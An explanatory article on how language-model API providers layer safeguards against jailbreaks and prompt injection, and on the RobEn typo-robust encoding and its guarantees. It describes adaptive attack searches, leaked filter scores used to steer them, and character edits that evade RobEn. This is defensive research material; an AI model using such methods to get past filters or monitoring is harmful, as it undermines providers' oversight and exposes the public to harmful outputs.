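# How well language-model API providers' safeguards withstand adaptive prompt attacks, and what robust encodings can add

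## What does an API provider defend, and what makes an attack adaptive?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Many of the most capable models run only on company servers, and customers reach them through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a prompt and receive an answer. Companies that sell this access, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, are API providers. The provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) private, and the customer sees only the responses.

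Providers try to stop their models from helping with certain tasks, such as building weapons or breaking into computers. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to prevent such help. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give such help anyway. The provider has to put its safeguards in place first, and the attacker can then try something, look at the result and try again.

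### The path of a request

Suppose a user sends a hosted model a request that the provider forbids. The request takes a broadly similar route at each provider, though providers differ in which of the following stages they run and in what order.

Each request comes from an account, so the provider knows which organisation sent it before any software examines the content. If the organisation has many users, OpenAI recommends that it attach a stable code for each one, called a "safety identifier", so that OpenAI can block one user without blocking the others. The provider controls who may hold an account, which models the account can use and when access ends. OpenAI runs a reviewed access programme for specialist hacking models, and each approval covers only a particular person or service, organisation, project and model, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. An organisation whose requests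 repeatedly reach a high risk level gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. An attacker can see the error, the email and the ban, but not the rule that triggered them.

Next comes the input filter, a separate classifier that inspects the prompt and can block it. Microsoft runs both prompts and answers through several such classifiers. The provider chooses what they look for and how sensitive they are, though it may leave some settings to the customer. Providers differ in how much they tell the caller. Google's Gemini API returns a code for the reason a prompt failed, which may be just "other", according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes an option that returns the category of harm, a severity level on a four-step scale from "safe"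 to "high", and a flag for whether the filter detected an attack in the prompt. The caller can get these annotations even from filters that the customer has set not to block.

A prompt that passes the filter reaches the model, which the provider has trained to refuse harmful requests. At this stage, the provider controls the reply through that training and any standing instructions it adds to the prompt. The attacker sees the reply and learns more from a partial answer than from a flat refusal.

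An output filter then checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three cases that a caller can tell apart. If a classifier stops the answer midway, the API returns a refusal marker with a policy category such as "cyber". If the input fails a validation check, the API returns an error code. If the model itself declines, the refusal comes as ordinary text. OpenAI sometimes holds back the start of an answer while it runs further checks, and if a check fails, the caller receives nothing. Users can notice the delay, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

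Providers return all these signals so that honest developers can learn why their product failed to answer a user. An attacker with an account receives them too, but one who attacks through another company's chatbot sees only what that company passes on.

Finally, the provider keeps records. By default, OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. A provider can use such records to find patterns that no single request shows. Microsoft, for example, looks for content and behaviour that recur across requests. The caller cannot see the logs and learns of them only through a later warning or ban. Some customers have permission to keep their content out of the logs, and for cybersecurity OpenAI compensates by adding blocks on individual requests from those organisations.

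### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the provider's restrictions. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, to make the model act against the intent of its user or of the developer who built the application. The user is then usually the victim. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) traces both attacks to the same weakness, which is that one party's input can get around restrictions another party set by training or instruction. The paper also includes "direct" prompt injection, in which the user attacks the application developer's restrictions. For a defender, this is close to a jailbreak because the hostile text comes from the user.

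Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in the harm they do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) associates jailbreaks with content that endangers the public, and injections with damage to particular users, such as stolen data or emails sent without permission. The attacks also reach the model differently. A jailbreaker needs an account, or the use of someone else's, and the provider can ban it. Someone who plants an instruction doesn't need one, because the text reaches the model through the victim's account, so a ban would punish the victim.

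Yet defenders use much the same tools against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They train the model on examples of attacks, reword its system prompt, or screen its inputs with a classifier. Jailbreaks are the main subject from here on, with injection results used as evidence where they test the same kind of defence.

### Attack families, and attacks that change

An attack family is a set of input changes that share a mechanism. One-letter typos are one family, translations into rarely used languages are another, and strings that an automated search finds and appends to a request are a third. An attack instantiation is one concrete attack, or one narrow family, that a defence was built or tested against. Test results apply to instantiations, but readers easily mistake them for results about the whole family or about attacks in general.

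How well a likelihood filter works can depend heavily on the form of the attack. Such a filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Anwar and colleagues reported that, as of late 2023, attacks that used a model's internals to search for a string had difficulty getting past these filters because the strings looked like gibberish. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a likelihood filter on 100 harmful requests in two forms. The filter blocked all 100 when the same fixed string was appended to each request. At the same threshold, it blocked none when a search had instead rewritten each request as fluent text.

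In the same test, a guard model, which is a language model used as a classifier, blocked between 96 and 98 per cent of requests, whether they were plain, carried the string or had been rewritten. A probe, which reads a model's internal activity, blocked 89 per cent of the plain requests to the small open model Vicuna-7B, 22 per cent of those with the string and none of the fluent rewrites. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the corresponding figures were 94, 93 and 49 per cent. A block rate alone doesn't measure security, because the model may refuse requests that the filter lets through. But block rates can vary so much between attacks that any claim about a filter's strength needs to name the attack.

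An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the defence's design or responses, and static if the tester fixed it before testing the defence. Nasr and colleagues complain that most published defences for language models have faced only static attacks, usually a set of prompts that had worked on earlier models. Some researchers do run an automated search against their defence, but they use an existing search method without tailoring it to the defence, which defeats most of the purpose of adaptive testing.

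The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran all follow a loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores how well each one did, and uses the promising ones to propose the next batch. A human or a program can do this. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, a defence against injection that marks off parts of the prompt with special delimiters so that the model attends to the right text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, had a success rate as low as 1 per cent against it, while the adaptive search had a success rate above 95 per cent.

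The defence was the same in both measurements. The first showed only that a particular stock of prompts no longer worked, which is useful to know if most attackers copy their prompts from others. It did not show how the defence would perform against someone who set out to beat it. Nasr and colleagues state that adaptive tests are limited too, because they can show that a defence is broken, but a failure to break it proves nothing about the next attacker.

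### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of target tasks, on which an attack succeeds. The rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts attempts or tasks.

Suppose a tester tries each of 100 forbidden requests 100 times against the same defence, and each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success. About 100 of the 10,000 attempts will succeed. But a request gets through if any one of its attempts succeeds, and the chance of that is $1-(1-0.01)^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. The provider could therefore correctly report that it stops 99 per cent of attempts, even though about 63 of the 100 requests got through.

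If instead one of the 100 requests succeeds every time and the other 99 never do, the rate per attempt is still 1 per cent, but the rate per task drops from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. So a provider cannot judge its exposure to a patient attacker from the per-attempt rate alone. It also needs to know how the successes are spread over the tasks and how many attempts an attacker can make.

Published comparisons mix the two units. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported 89 per cent success for its own method against a Llama 2 model and 31 per cent for an established rival. The new method had 392 tries at each task, while the rival had one. With 392 tries, a request with only a 1 per cent chance per try succeeds at least once about 98 per cent of the time. They also sent unmodified harmful requests to the smallest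 Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of the requests. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88 per cent on that model. The judges of success were not identical, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that the jailbreak works better than repeating the request.

The judge is another source of error. A person, or more often a classifier, decides whether an answer was harmful, and mistakes can skew comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks succeed against each of two systems exactly half the time and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two, the measured success rate is 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other. The list of forbidden requests can also distort results.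 The same researchers examined ten requests about political activities in one widely used set and found only one whose answer would clearly have broken the relevant policy.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker sees

Computer security conventionally judges a defence against an adversary who knows how the system works and has ample computing power, a practice that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Designs leak, staff move, and attackers learn a lot by probing, so a defence that depends on its design staying secret may stop working at any time. Testing against the strongest informed attacker measures what the defence contributes without that secrecy.

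Secrecy about its design gave only limited protection to MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. MELON runs a model twice, the second time with a hidden dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. An automated search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about this design, and 95 per cent of the time with full information.

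An attacker who knows a system's design may still have limited access to the system itself. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with the weights can compute exactly how each change to the prompt affects the model's output. An attacker with access to scores can send prompts and see the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs. An attacker with text-only access sees only the finished answer.

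An outside attacker on a commercial API does not have the model's weights, but may have access to scores, depending on the product. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message rejecting a request for token probabilities from a reasoning model, though availability seems to depend on the model and its settings. Filters can also return scores, such as Microsoft's coarse severity levels. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four stand-alone injection filters, they fed each filter's confidence score back into the search, which then succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent against the fourth. Those rates do not directly apply to a caller who receives only a refusal, because that caller has less information to guide the search.

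Even so, text-only access is weak protection. An attacker can develop a prompt on an open model, whose weights anyone may download, and try it on the closed one. Anwar and colleagues note that researchers often see such transfer but cannot yet predict it. People can also succeed without scores. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 participants, with limited information and feedback, beat every defence. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants succeeded in all of them and the automated search in 69 per cent. The 100 per cent figure combines the participants' results, so it is weak evidence of what one person would achieve, but a provider with a public API also faces many attackers.

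The access levels don't account for how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave effort out because they want to know whether a defence works, and they don't count a few days of computing time as real security. Effort does matter to a provider, because adapting an attack takes repeated attempts, all of which pass through an account and most of which leave a trace in a log. Banning an account after 20 suspicious requests would not improve the filter, but it could end a search that needed thousands of requests, unless the attacker has more accounts.

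The security of the whole service may therefore differ from that of the model inside it. Anwar and colleagues judged that current models are not robust to hostile inputs, and in 2024 they listed as an open problem "Can we design secure systems around non-robust LLMs", for instance by filtering outputs or preprocessing inputs. They also asked whether researchers could devise efficient adaptive attacks on such systems, since without them nobody could tell whether the systems were secure. They gave two reasons for doubt: a resourceful attacker should in principle find a way past any combination of added components, and a series of harmless-looking answers may add up to a harmful one. Typo-robust encoding, which maps many misspellings of a word to a single code before the model reads it, is unusual among preprocessing methods because it comes with a guarantee.

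## How does a typo-robust encoding work, and what does it guarantee?

A typo-robust encoding gives each word a code, and a misspelling that leaves the code unchanged also leaves the model's answer unchanged. RobEn, short for "robust encodings", is a method for building such encodings. Jones, Jia and colleagues designed it in *Robust Encodings* (2020) for classifiers, programs that sort text into classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. They paired it with BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt to such tasks by further training. A provider's input filter is also a classifier, but a chat model writes free text, which raises problems of its own.

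### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, built a corrector that fixes misspellings before the text reaches a classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, because people can often read words whose inner letters are jumbled. A neural network then predicts the intended word at each position in the sentence. When the network can't identify a word, the corrector can leave it unchanged, pass it to a second network with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a".

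On film reviews, one well-chosen typo per review cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3 to 45.8 per cent. The corrector that fell back on a neutral word raised it to 75.0 per cent. The corrector with the larger second network got fewer words wrong (6.9 in 100, against 10.6), but BERT's accuracy with it was only 73.0 per cent.

Pruthi and colleagues explain this result by what they call sensitivity. They misspelled one word of a sentence in every allowed way, ran each variant through the corrector, and calculated the number of different inputs the classifier would receive as a share of all the variants. The share was 14.7 per cent with the second network and 11.3 per cent with the neutral word. Each different input gives an attacker another chance to find one that the classifier gets wrong. A corrector that always makes the same mistake can therefore be safer than one that makes fewer but more varied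 mistakes.

Jones and colleagues designed an encoding that only has to map a word and its misspellings to as few different codes as possible. It does not try to recover the intended word.

### Predicting from codes

A RobEn classifier has two parts, and its prediction for a sentence $x$ is

$$f_\alpha(x)=g(\alpha(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed function that turns the sentence into a sequence of codes, and $g$ is a model that turns the codes into a class. The developer encodes the training examples with $\alpha$ and trains $g$ on them as usual. Since $g$ never receives the original spelling, an attacker can influence the prediction only by changing the codes.

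The encoding function doesn't depend on the task, so a developer can build it once and put it in front of a review classifier, a paraphrase detector or any other model. Jones and colleagues used the same encodings for all their tasks. Earlier methods with robustness guarantees needed special training for each task and gave no useful bounds for a model as large as BERT.

### The typos that the guarantee covers

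The attack family allows one typo in every word of the text, each chosen independently. The attacker may insert a lowercase letter, delete a character, replace a character with another letter, or swap two neighbouring characters. The first and last characters of each word must stay the same.

This allows very many versions of even a short sentence. The word "was" has 78 allowed forms: the word itself, one deletion, 25 replacements of the middle letter and 51 distinct insertions. "The" also has 78, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390. The sentence "the movie was miserable" therefore has $78\times182\times78\times390=431{,}842{,}320$ allowed versions. Reviews in SST-2, a standard set of film reviews, have about $10^{97}$ allowed versions on average. If the attacker could misspell only two words per review, as in the tests of the typo corrector, the average would be about 5 million.

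### Standard, attack and robust accuracy

Let $y$ be the correct class of a sentence $x$, and let $B(x)$ be the set of all versions of $x$ that the attack family allows, including $x$ itself. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over examples. Jones and colleagues use three measures of accuracy:

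$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}(f;a)=\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(a(x))=y]$$

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered sentences that the classifier gets right. Attack accuracy is the share it gets right when a search procedure $a$ replaces each sentence with one altered version. Robust accuracy is the share of sentences for which the classifier gets every version in $B(x)$ right.

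Attack accuracy can never be lower than robust accuracy, because the version the search picks is in $B(x)$, but it can easily be higher. Suppose a sentence has a million allowed versions, the classifier fails on one of them, and the search tries 5,000 others. Attack accuracy then counts the example as a success, although robust accuracy counts it as a failure. A weak search therefore makes a defence look better than it is. The fixed attacks on Spotlighting likewise gave only a very loose upper bound on its robustness.

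Some methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy. They prove for certain examples that no allowed change can alter the prediction, and the share of examples for which they can prove this is called certified accuracy. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, measured accuracy under attack, robust accuracy and certified accuracy for a small network on film reviews, allowing one character edit anywhere in the text. Accuracy under a strong attack was 45.26 per cent. Robust accuracy, which they found by trying every possible edit, was 45.22 per cent. Certified accuracy was only 18.69 per cent, so their method certified less than half of the reviews that were in fact safe. They could try every edit because a review had at most about 34,000 versions, but this would be impossible with $10^{97}$ versions.

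### Linking words that share a typo

RobEn encodes a sentence word by word. If the sentence consists of the words $x_1,\dots,x_L$, then

$$\alpha(x)=[\pi(x_1),\pi(x_2),\dots,\pi(x_L)],$$

where $\pi$ gives the code of a single word. Jones and colleagues started from the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English, keeping only words that also appear in a widely used set of word vectors. They sorted this vocabulary into clusters and gave each cluster one code.

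Two words are linked if the same string is an allowed typo of both. "At" and "abet" are linked because "aet" is "at" with a letter inserted and "abet" with a letter deleted. If the two words have different codes, the code for "aet" can match only one of them, so an attacker can change the other word's code by replacing that word with "aet". To rule this out entirely, linked words have to share a cluster.

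Links form chains, however. "Abet" is also linked to "about", since both can become "abot". "At" and "about" share no typo, but both have to share a code with "abet", so all three are in the same cluster. A group of words connected by such chains is called a connected component, and the simpler version of RobEn gives each component a single code.

RobEn also has to encode strings outside the vocabulary, including typos. Each gets the code of the most frequent vocabulary word it could be a typo of, or a special code for unknown words if there is no such word. A rare surname may therefore be encoded as a common word or as an unknown word.

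The codes could in principle be arbitrary symbols. Jones and colleagues used each cluster's most frequent word as its code, and BERT's marker for a missing word as the unknown code, so that BERT could use what it had already learned about English. The model receives a sentence of common words, some of which the writer did not choose.

### Stability against fidelity

An encoding's stability is how consistently it gives all allowed variants of an input the same code, and its fidelity is how well it keeps apart inputs that a task needs to distinguish. An encoding needs both, because giving every text the same code is perfectly stable but useless for classification, and leaving every text unchanged has perfect fidelity but offers no protection. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes the same point about encodings that represent a whole text as a vector.

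Robust accuracy alone doesn't show whether a classifier has been made too stable. In one experiment by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, training that strongly favoured stability produced a network with a certified accuracy of 55.7 per cent on film reviews. Its standard accuracy was 56.2 per cent, about what a program would get by giving every review the same answer.

Jones and colleagues wrote both properties as formulas so that an algorithm could balance them. Let $\rho(w)$ be the frequency of word $w$, with the frequencies adding up to 1, and let $B_\pi(w)$ be the set of codes that an attacker can reach by misspelling $w$. The stability of a clustering $C$ is

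$$\mathrm{Stab}(C)=-\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|,$$

which is the average number of reachable codes per word, with a minus sign. The best possible value is $-1$, when every word has exactly one.

For fidelity, each word $w_i$ has a vector $\vec v_i$ with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Each cluster $C_j$ has a vector too, written $\vec\mu_j$. Its entry for a word in the cluster is that word's share of the cluster's total frequency, and its entries for all other words are 0. Fidelity is the average squared distance between a word and its cluster, again with a minus sign:

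$$\mathrm{Fid}(C)=-\sum_i\rho(w_i)\,\lVert\vec v_i-\vec\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2,$$

where $c(i)$ is the cluster that contains $w_i$. The weights reflect how training works. If "at" and "abet" share a code, the model meets that code mostly where the text had "at", and learns to treat it as "at". Sentences with "abet" suffer, but they are rare. Merging two common words costs much more.

The combined objective is

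$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C),$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Jones and colleagues write in places that they minimise $\Phi$. But both terms are costs with a minus sign, so a higher value is better, and their main description of the algorithm merges clusters when doing so increases $\Phi$. The objective therefore makes sense only as something to maximise.

The algorithm is a form of agglomerative clustering, which builds large clusters out of small ones. It starts with every word in its own cluster. At each step, it considers every pair of clusters that contain linked words and merges the pair that raises $\Phi$ the most. It stops when no merge would raise $\Phi$. This doesn't always find the best clustering, because the algorithm never undoes a merge. At $\gamma=0$ only stability counts, and the connected components already maximise it. At $\gamma=1$ every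 word keeps its own code.

### A worked example with three words

In this example, the vocabulary contains only "at", "about" and "abet", with invented frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\gamma=0.3$, the value that Jones and colleagues used. "Abet" is linked to both "at" and "about", which are not linked to each other.

Suppose first that all three words share one cluster. Every typo then leads to the same code, so each word has one reachable code:

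$$\mathrm{Stab}=-(0.6\cdot1+0.3\cdot1+0.1\cdot1)=-1.$$

The cluster's vector is $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$. Its squared distance from "at", whose vector is $(1,0,0)$, is $0.4^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.26$. For "about" it is $0.6^2+0.7^2+0.1^2=0.86$, and for "abet" it is $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.9^2=1.26$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Fid}=-(0.6\cdot0.26+0.3\cdot0.86+0.1\cdot1.26)=-0.54,$$

$$\Phi=0.3\cdot(-0.54)+0.7\cdot(-1)=-0.862.$$

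Now give each word its own cluster. No word is at any distance from its cluster, so fidelity is 0. The shared typo "aet" gets the code of "at", which is more frequent than "abet", and "abot" gets the code of "about" for the same reason. "At" and "about" therefore have one reachable code each, while "abet" has three, namely its own and those of the other two words:

$$\mathrm{Stab}=-(0.6\cdot1+0.3\cdot1+0.1\cdot3)=-1.2,$$

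$$\Phi=0.3\cdot0+0.7\cdot(-1.2)=-0.84.$$

The rule for shared typos matters here because assigning "aet" to "abet" instead would have given "at" two reachable codes. That would have lost 0.6 in stability and gained only 0.1.

Finally, keep "at" separate and put "about" and "abet" together. "Abet" can still become "aet", which has the code of "at", so it has two reachable codes:

$$\mathrm{Stab}=-(0.6\cdot1+0.3\cdot1+0.1\cdot2)=-1.1.$$

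The vector of the joint cluster is $(0,\,0.75,\,0.25)$. The squared distance is $0.25^2+0.25^2=0.125$ for "about" and $0.75^2+0.75^2=1.125$ for "abet". So

$$\mathrm{Fid}=-(0.3\cdot0.125+0.1\cdot1.125)=-0.15,$$

$$\Phi=0.3\cdot(-0.15)+0.7\cdot(-1.1)=-0.815.$$

The algorithm finds this total, which is the highest of the three. It starts with separate clusters, which total $-0.84$. Merging "at" with "abet" would raise the total to roughly $-0.821$, but merging "about" with "abet" raises it to $-0.815$, so the algorithm merges "about" with "abet". Adding "at" would lower the total to $-0.862$, so it stops. From then on, BERT receives "about" wherever a text contains "abet".

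With these frequencies, a single cluster is best if $\gamma$ is below about 0.20, and three separate clusters are best if it is above 0.40.

### Why the robust figure is exact

Robust accuracy requires the classifier to be right on every allowed version of a sentence. In a RobEn classifier, versions with the same encoding always get the same prediction, so it is enough to check each different encoding once. If $B_\alpha(x)$ is the set of encodings that the allowed versions of $x$ lead to, then

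$$\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[g(\alpha(\tilde x))=y]=\min_{z\in B_\alpha(x)}\mathbf{1}[g(z)=y].$$

The right-hand side covers the same attacks as the left-hand side with far fewer calculations. RobEn encodes each word separately, so a sentence's possible encodings are easy to list. If one word in a sentence has two reachable codes, another has three and the rest have one, the sentence has six encodings, no matter how many misspelled versions it has.

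With agglomerative encodings, 66 per cent of SST-2 reviews have just one encoding, so no allowed combination of typos can affect their predictions. In RTE, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another, the share is 25 per cent. Most inputs in both datasets have fewer than nine encodings. With connected-component encodings, the single-encoding shares rise to 87 per cent for SST-2 and 40 per cent for RTE. They fall short of 100 per cent because texts contain words outside the vocabulary, and a typo in such a word can still change its code.

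Jones and colleagues counted an example as a failure if it had more than 10,000 encodings, which was too many to check. This affected 0.009 per cent of the test examples, so the reported figures could be too low by at most that amount, but not too high.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker searches. Even an attacker who knows the encoding and the model's weights, and can make unlimited attempts, can choose only from the typos in $B(x)$, and the calculation has covered them all. For this attack family, it settles whether a better attacker would have succeeded, which an adaptive test leaves open. The classifier can still be wrong, and if it misjudges a correctly spelled sentence that has only one encoding, it misjudges every misspelled version too.

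### Results on six tasks

Jones and colleagues tested RobEn on six language tasks from GLUE, a standard collection that includes SST-2 and RTE. They could not compute robust accuracy for the systems without RobEn, so they searched for harmful typos instead. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks, in per cent.

| System | Standard | Under the search attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
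| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | unknown |
| BERT with random typos in its training data | 83.1 | 12.2 | unknown |
| Typo corrector and BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | unknown |
| Connected-component encodings and BERT | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Agglomerative encodings and BERT | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The search kept only the five most promising versions of a sentence at each step and tried only a handful of typos per word, yet it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.2 to 6.6 per cent and the typo corrector's from 78.2 to 35.3 per cent. The corrector's attack accuracy is 36 points below the agglomerative encodings' robust accuracy. A stronger search could only have lowered the corrector's figure, so the true gap is at least that large.

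In each of the six tasks, misspelling at most four words was enough to bring RobEn's accuracy down to the robust figure.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On SST-2, agglomerative encodings had a standard accuracy of 83.1 per cent and a robust accuracy of 80.7 per cent, a drop of only 2.4 points, even though about a third of the reviews had more than one encoding. On RTE, standard accuracy was 59.2 per cent and robust accuracy was 49.8 per cent. The guarantee is just as valid for RTE, but it ensures very little there, because RTE has two possible answers and tossing a coin once for each example and keeping the result would do no worse.

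The setting of $\gamma$ may also favour SST-2. Jones and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the highest robust accuracy on a separate part of that dataset. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 increased both standard accuracy and the damage from typos, so robust accuracy rose and then fell.

### What the lost accuracy buys

Agglomerative encodings have 10.1 points lower standard accuracy than plain BERT. The error rate rises from 13.8 to 23.9 per cent, so users who spell correctly see about 70 per cent more mistakes. The loss is smallest on one of the paraphrase tasks, at 3.9 points, and largest on MNLI, a larger task of the same kind as RTE, at 15.5 points.

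Whether RobEn is worth using depends on how many inputs come from attackers. If a share $q$ of inputs carries the most harmful typos, BERT's overall accuracy is about $86.2(1-q)+6.6q$ and RobEn's is $76.1(1-q)+71.3q$. The two are equal when $q$ is about 13.5 per cent, and below that BERT makes fewer mistakes. The typo corrector's standard accuracy is only 2.1 points higher than RobEn's, and RobEn is more accurate overall than the corrector once attacks exceed about 5.5 per cent of inputs. These estimates treat every mistake as equally costly, and RobEn's accuracy under attack assumes the worst possible typos.

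A security filter is different, because one harmful request that gets through may matter more than many small errors. RobEn's advantage then looks larger, since an attacker with a typo generator can defeat plain BERT on more than nine examples in ten. But RobEn still fails on 28.7 per cent of examples in the worst case, and most of these failures don't require typos, since it fails on 23.9 per cent of examples without any. If a filter built this way made similar errors on harmful prompts, an attacker would do better to look for correctly spelled requests that it misjudges than to add typos.

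The standard accuracy lost by using an encoding also depends on the attack family. Jones and colleagues tested RobEn against attacks that can rearrange the inner letters of each word in any order. These attacks reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.2 to 15.7 per cent. Connected-component encodings reached 81.4 per cent in standard, attack and robust accuracy, only 4.8 points below BERT's standard accuracy.

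Typos that only reorder a word's inner letters are easier to handle. Two words can share such a typo only if they have the same first letter, the same last letter and the same letters in between, as "form" and "from" do. A chain of shared typos therefore can't connect words with different letters. The clusters stay small, and the attacker can't change a word's code by reordering its inner letters. With one-edit typos, however, "at" and "about" can end up in the same cluster because a rare word shares a typo with each.

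### Typos outside the family

Real users can type whatever they like. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested RobEn on film reviews with a search that looks for the most damaging places in a sentence, tries different characters there and keeps the best change. The search needs the classifier's scores but not its weights.

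They began with limits from the earlier research. The search had to keep each word's first and last letters, change each word at most once, skip words of fewer than four letters and use only lowercase English letters. Under these limits, it succeeded on 0.96 per cent of the reviews against RobEn and on 70.34 per cent against the typo corrector. They then lifted one limit at a time, keeping the others in place. Against RobEn, the success rate rose to 71.72 per cent when the search could change last letters, to 88.93 per cent when it could change first letters, and to 98.09 per cent when it could use other characters. With no limits, the search succeeded every time.

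Lifting the remaining two limits made little difference. When the search could change short words, its success rate stayed at 0.96 per cent. RobEn's guarantee covers this case because its typo family includes typos in short words. When the search could change the same word twice, which the guarantee does not cover, it succeeded on 5.46 per cent of the reviews.

These results do not contradict the guarantee, because all the successful new attacks fall outside the family that Jones and colleagues defined. Jones and colleagues kept the outer letters fixed because psychological research suggests that people can still read such words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues dispute this choice of family, because an attacker can make one word unreadable if the reader still understands the sentence. They conclude that defences of this kind give a false sense of robustness. For a security system, their argument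 is the stronger one, because attackers do not have to stay within the limits the defender prepared for.

A developer could widen the family of typos to include changes to first and last letters, but more words would then share typos, and the algorithm would have to give more words the same code or let a word's typos reach more codes. Added spaces are also difficult to handle because they change the number of words, and RobEn encodes each word separately. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to synonyms, but encodings of meaning have their own difficulties.

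Few researchers have taken up the problem since. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) note a lack of new methods against misspellings since large language models arrived, probably because experiments on such models are expensive. Some later work reduces the effect of typos without giving a guarantee. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes a way to represent text by its bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It was tested on 110 pairs of correct and misspelled prompts in 11 subject categories. In 10 of the categories, the model's most likely next word stayed the same despite the misspelling at least as often as with a conventional method.

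Other researchers have developed guarantees for different families of edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) covers attackers who add, delete or replace whole words. The 2025 certificates by Abad Rocamora and colleagues cover character edits anywhere in a text, including first letters and spaces, but they are much weaker than RobEn's guarantees are for the family RobEn covers. On a set of news articles, the best of them covered 38.8 per cent of examples for one edit in the whole text and 13.9 per cent for two. The method also works only for a simple type of neural network and doesn't extend to transformers, such as BERT and today's large language models, partly because there is no general limit on how much a transformer's output can change when its input changes slightly. RobEn needs no such limit because it removes the difference between two spellings before the transformer receives them.

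## Does the guarantee survive the move to a chat model?

RobEn changes only the text that a model receives, so a developer could put it in front of a chat model as easily as in front of BERT. One part of the guarantee would carry over. If RobEn gives two spellings of a request the same code, the chat model receives the same input and draws its reply from the same probabilities.

Long prompts weaken even this part, because every extra word gives an attacker another chance to change the encoding. With agglomerative encodings, Jones and colleagues found that 66 per cent of SST-2 reviews had only one possible encoding. If a longer prompt behaved like ten such reviews joined together, the chance of it having only one would be about $0.66^{10}$, or 1.6 per cent. The number of possible encodings also multiplies with length, so nobody could check them all for a long document.

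The rest of the guarantee concerns accuracy, but a chat reply usually has no single correct answer to compare it with. A provider would have to check a narrower property, such as whether the system blocks or refuses a harmful request in every allowed spelling.

### Robust accuracy over two attack families

Suppose a provider has a filter with a guarantee for family A, such as typos, and attackers can also use family B, such as rewording. Let $r_A(x)$ equal 1 if the filter classifies every family-A version of $x$ correctly, and 0 otherwise, and define $r_B(x)$ in the same way for family B. The filter withstands both families on $x$ only if both values are 1, so

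$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(A\cup B)=\mathbb{E}\,[r_A(x)\,r_B(x)]\le\min\big(\mathbb{E}\,r_A(x),\ \mathbb{E}\,r_B(x)\big).$$

Robust accuracy over both families is therefore at most the lower of the two separate figures. If the figures are 71.3 per cent for A, which is RobEn's average against typos, and an assumed 10 per cent for B, the filter's robust accuracy against an attacker who can choose either family is between 5.2 and 10 per cent. The lower bound is $71.3+10-76.1=5.2$, because RobEn gets 76.1 per cent of unaltered examples right and only those can count towards either figure. An attacker who combines the families, for instance by adding typos to a reworded request, could push robust accuracy lower.

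Real attackers can try both families and keep whichever works, so the average of the two figures, about 41 per cent, would describe only an attacker who picks one at random.

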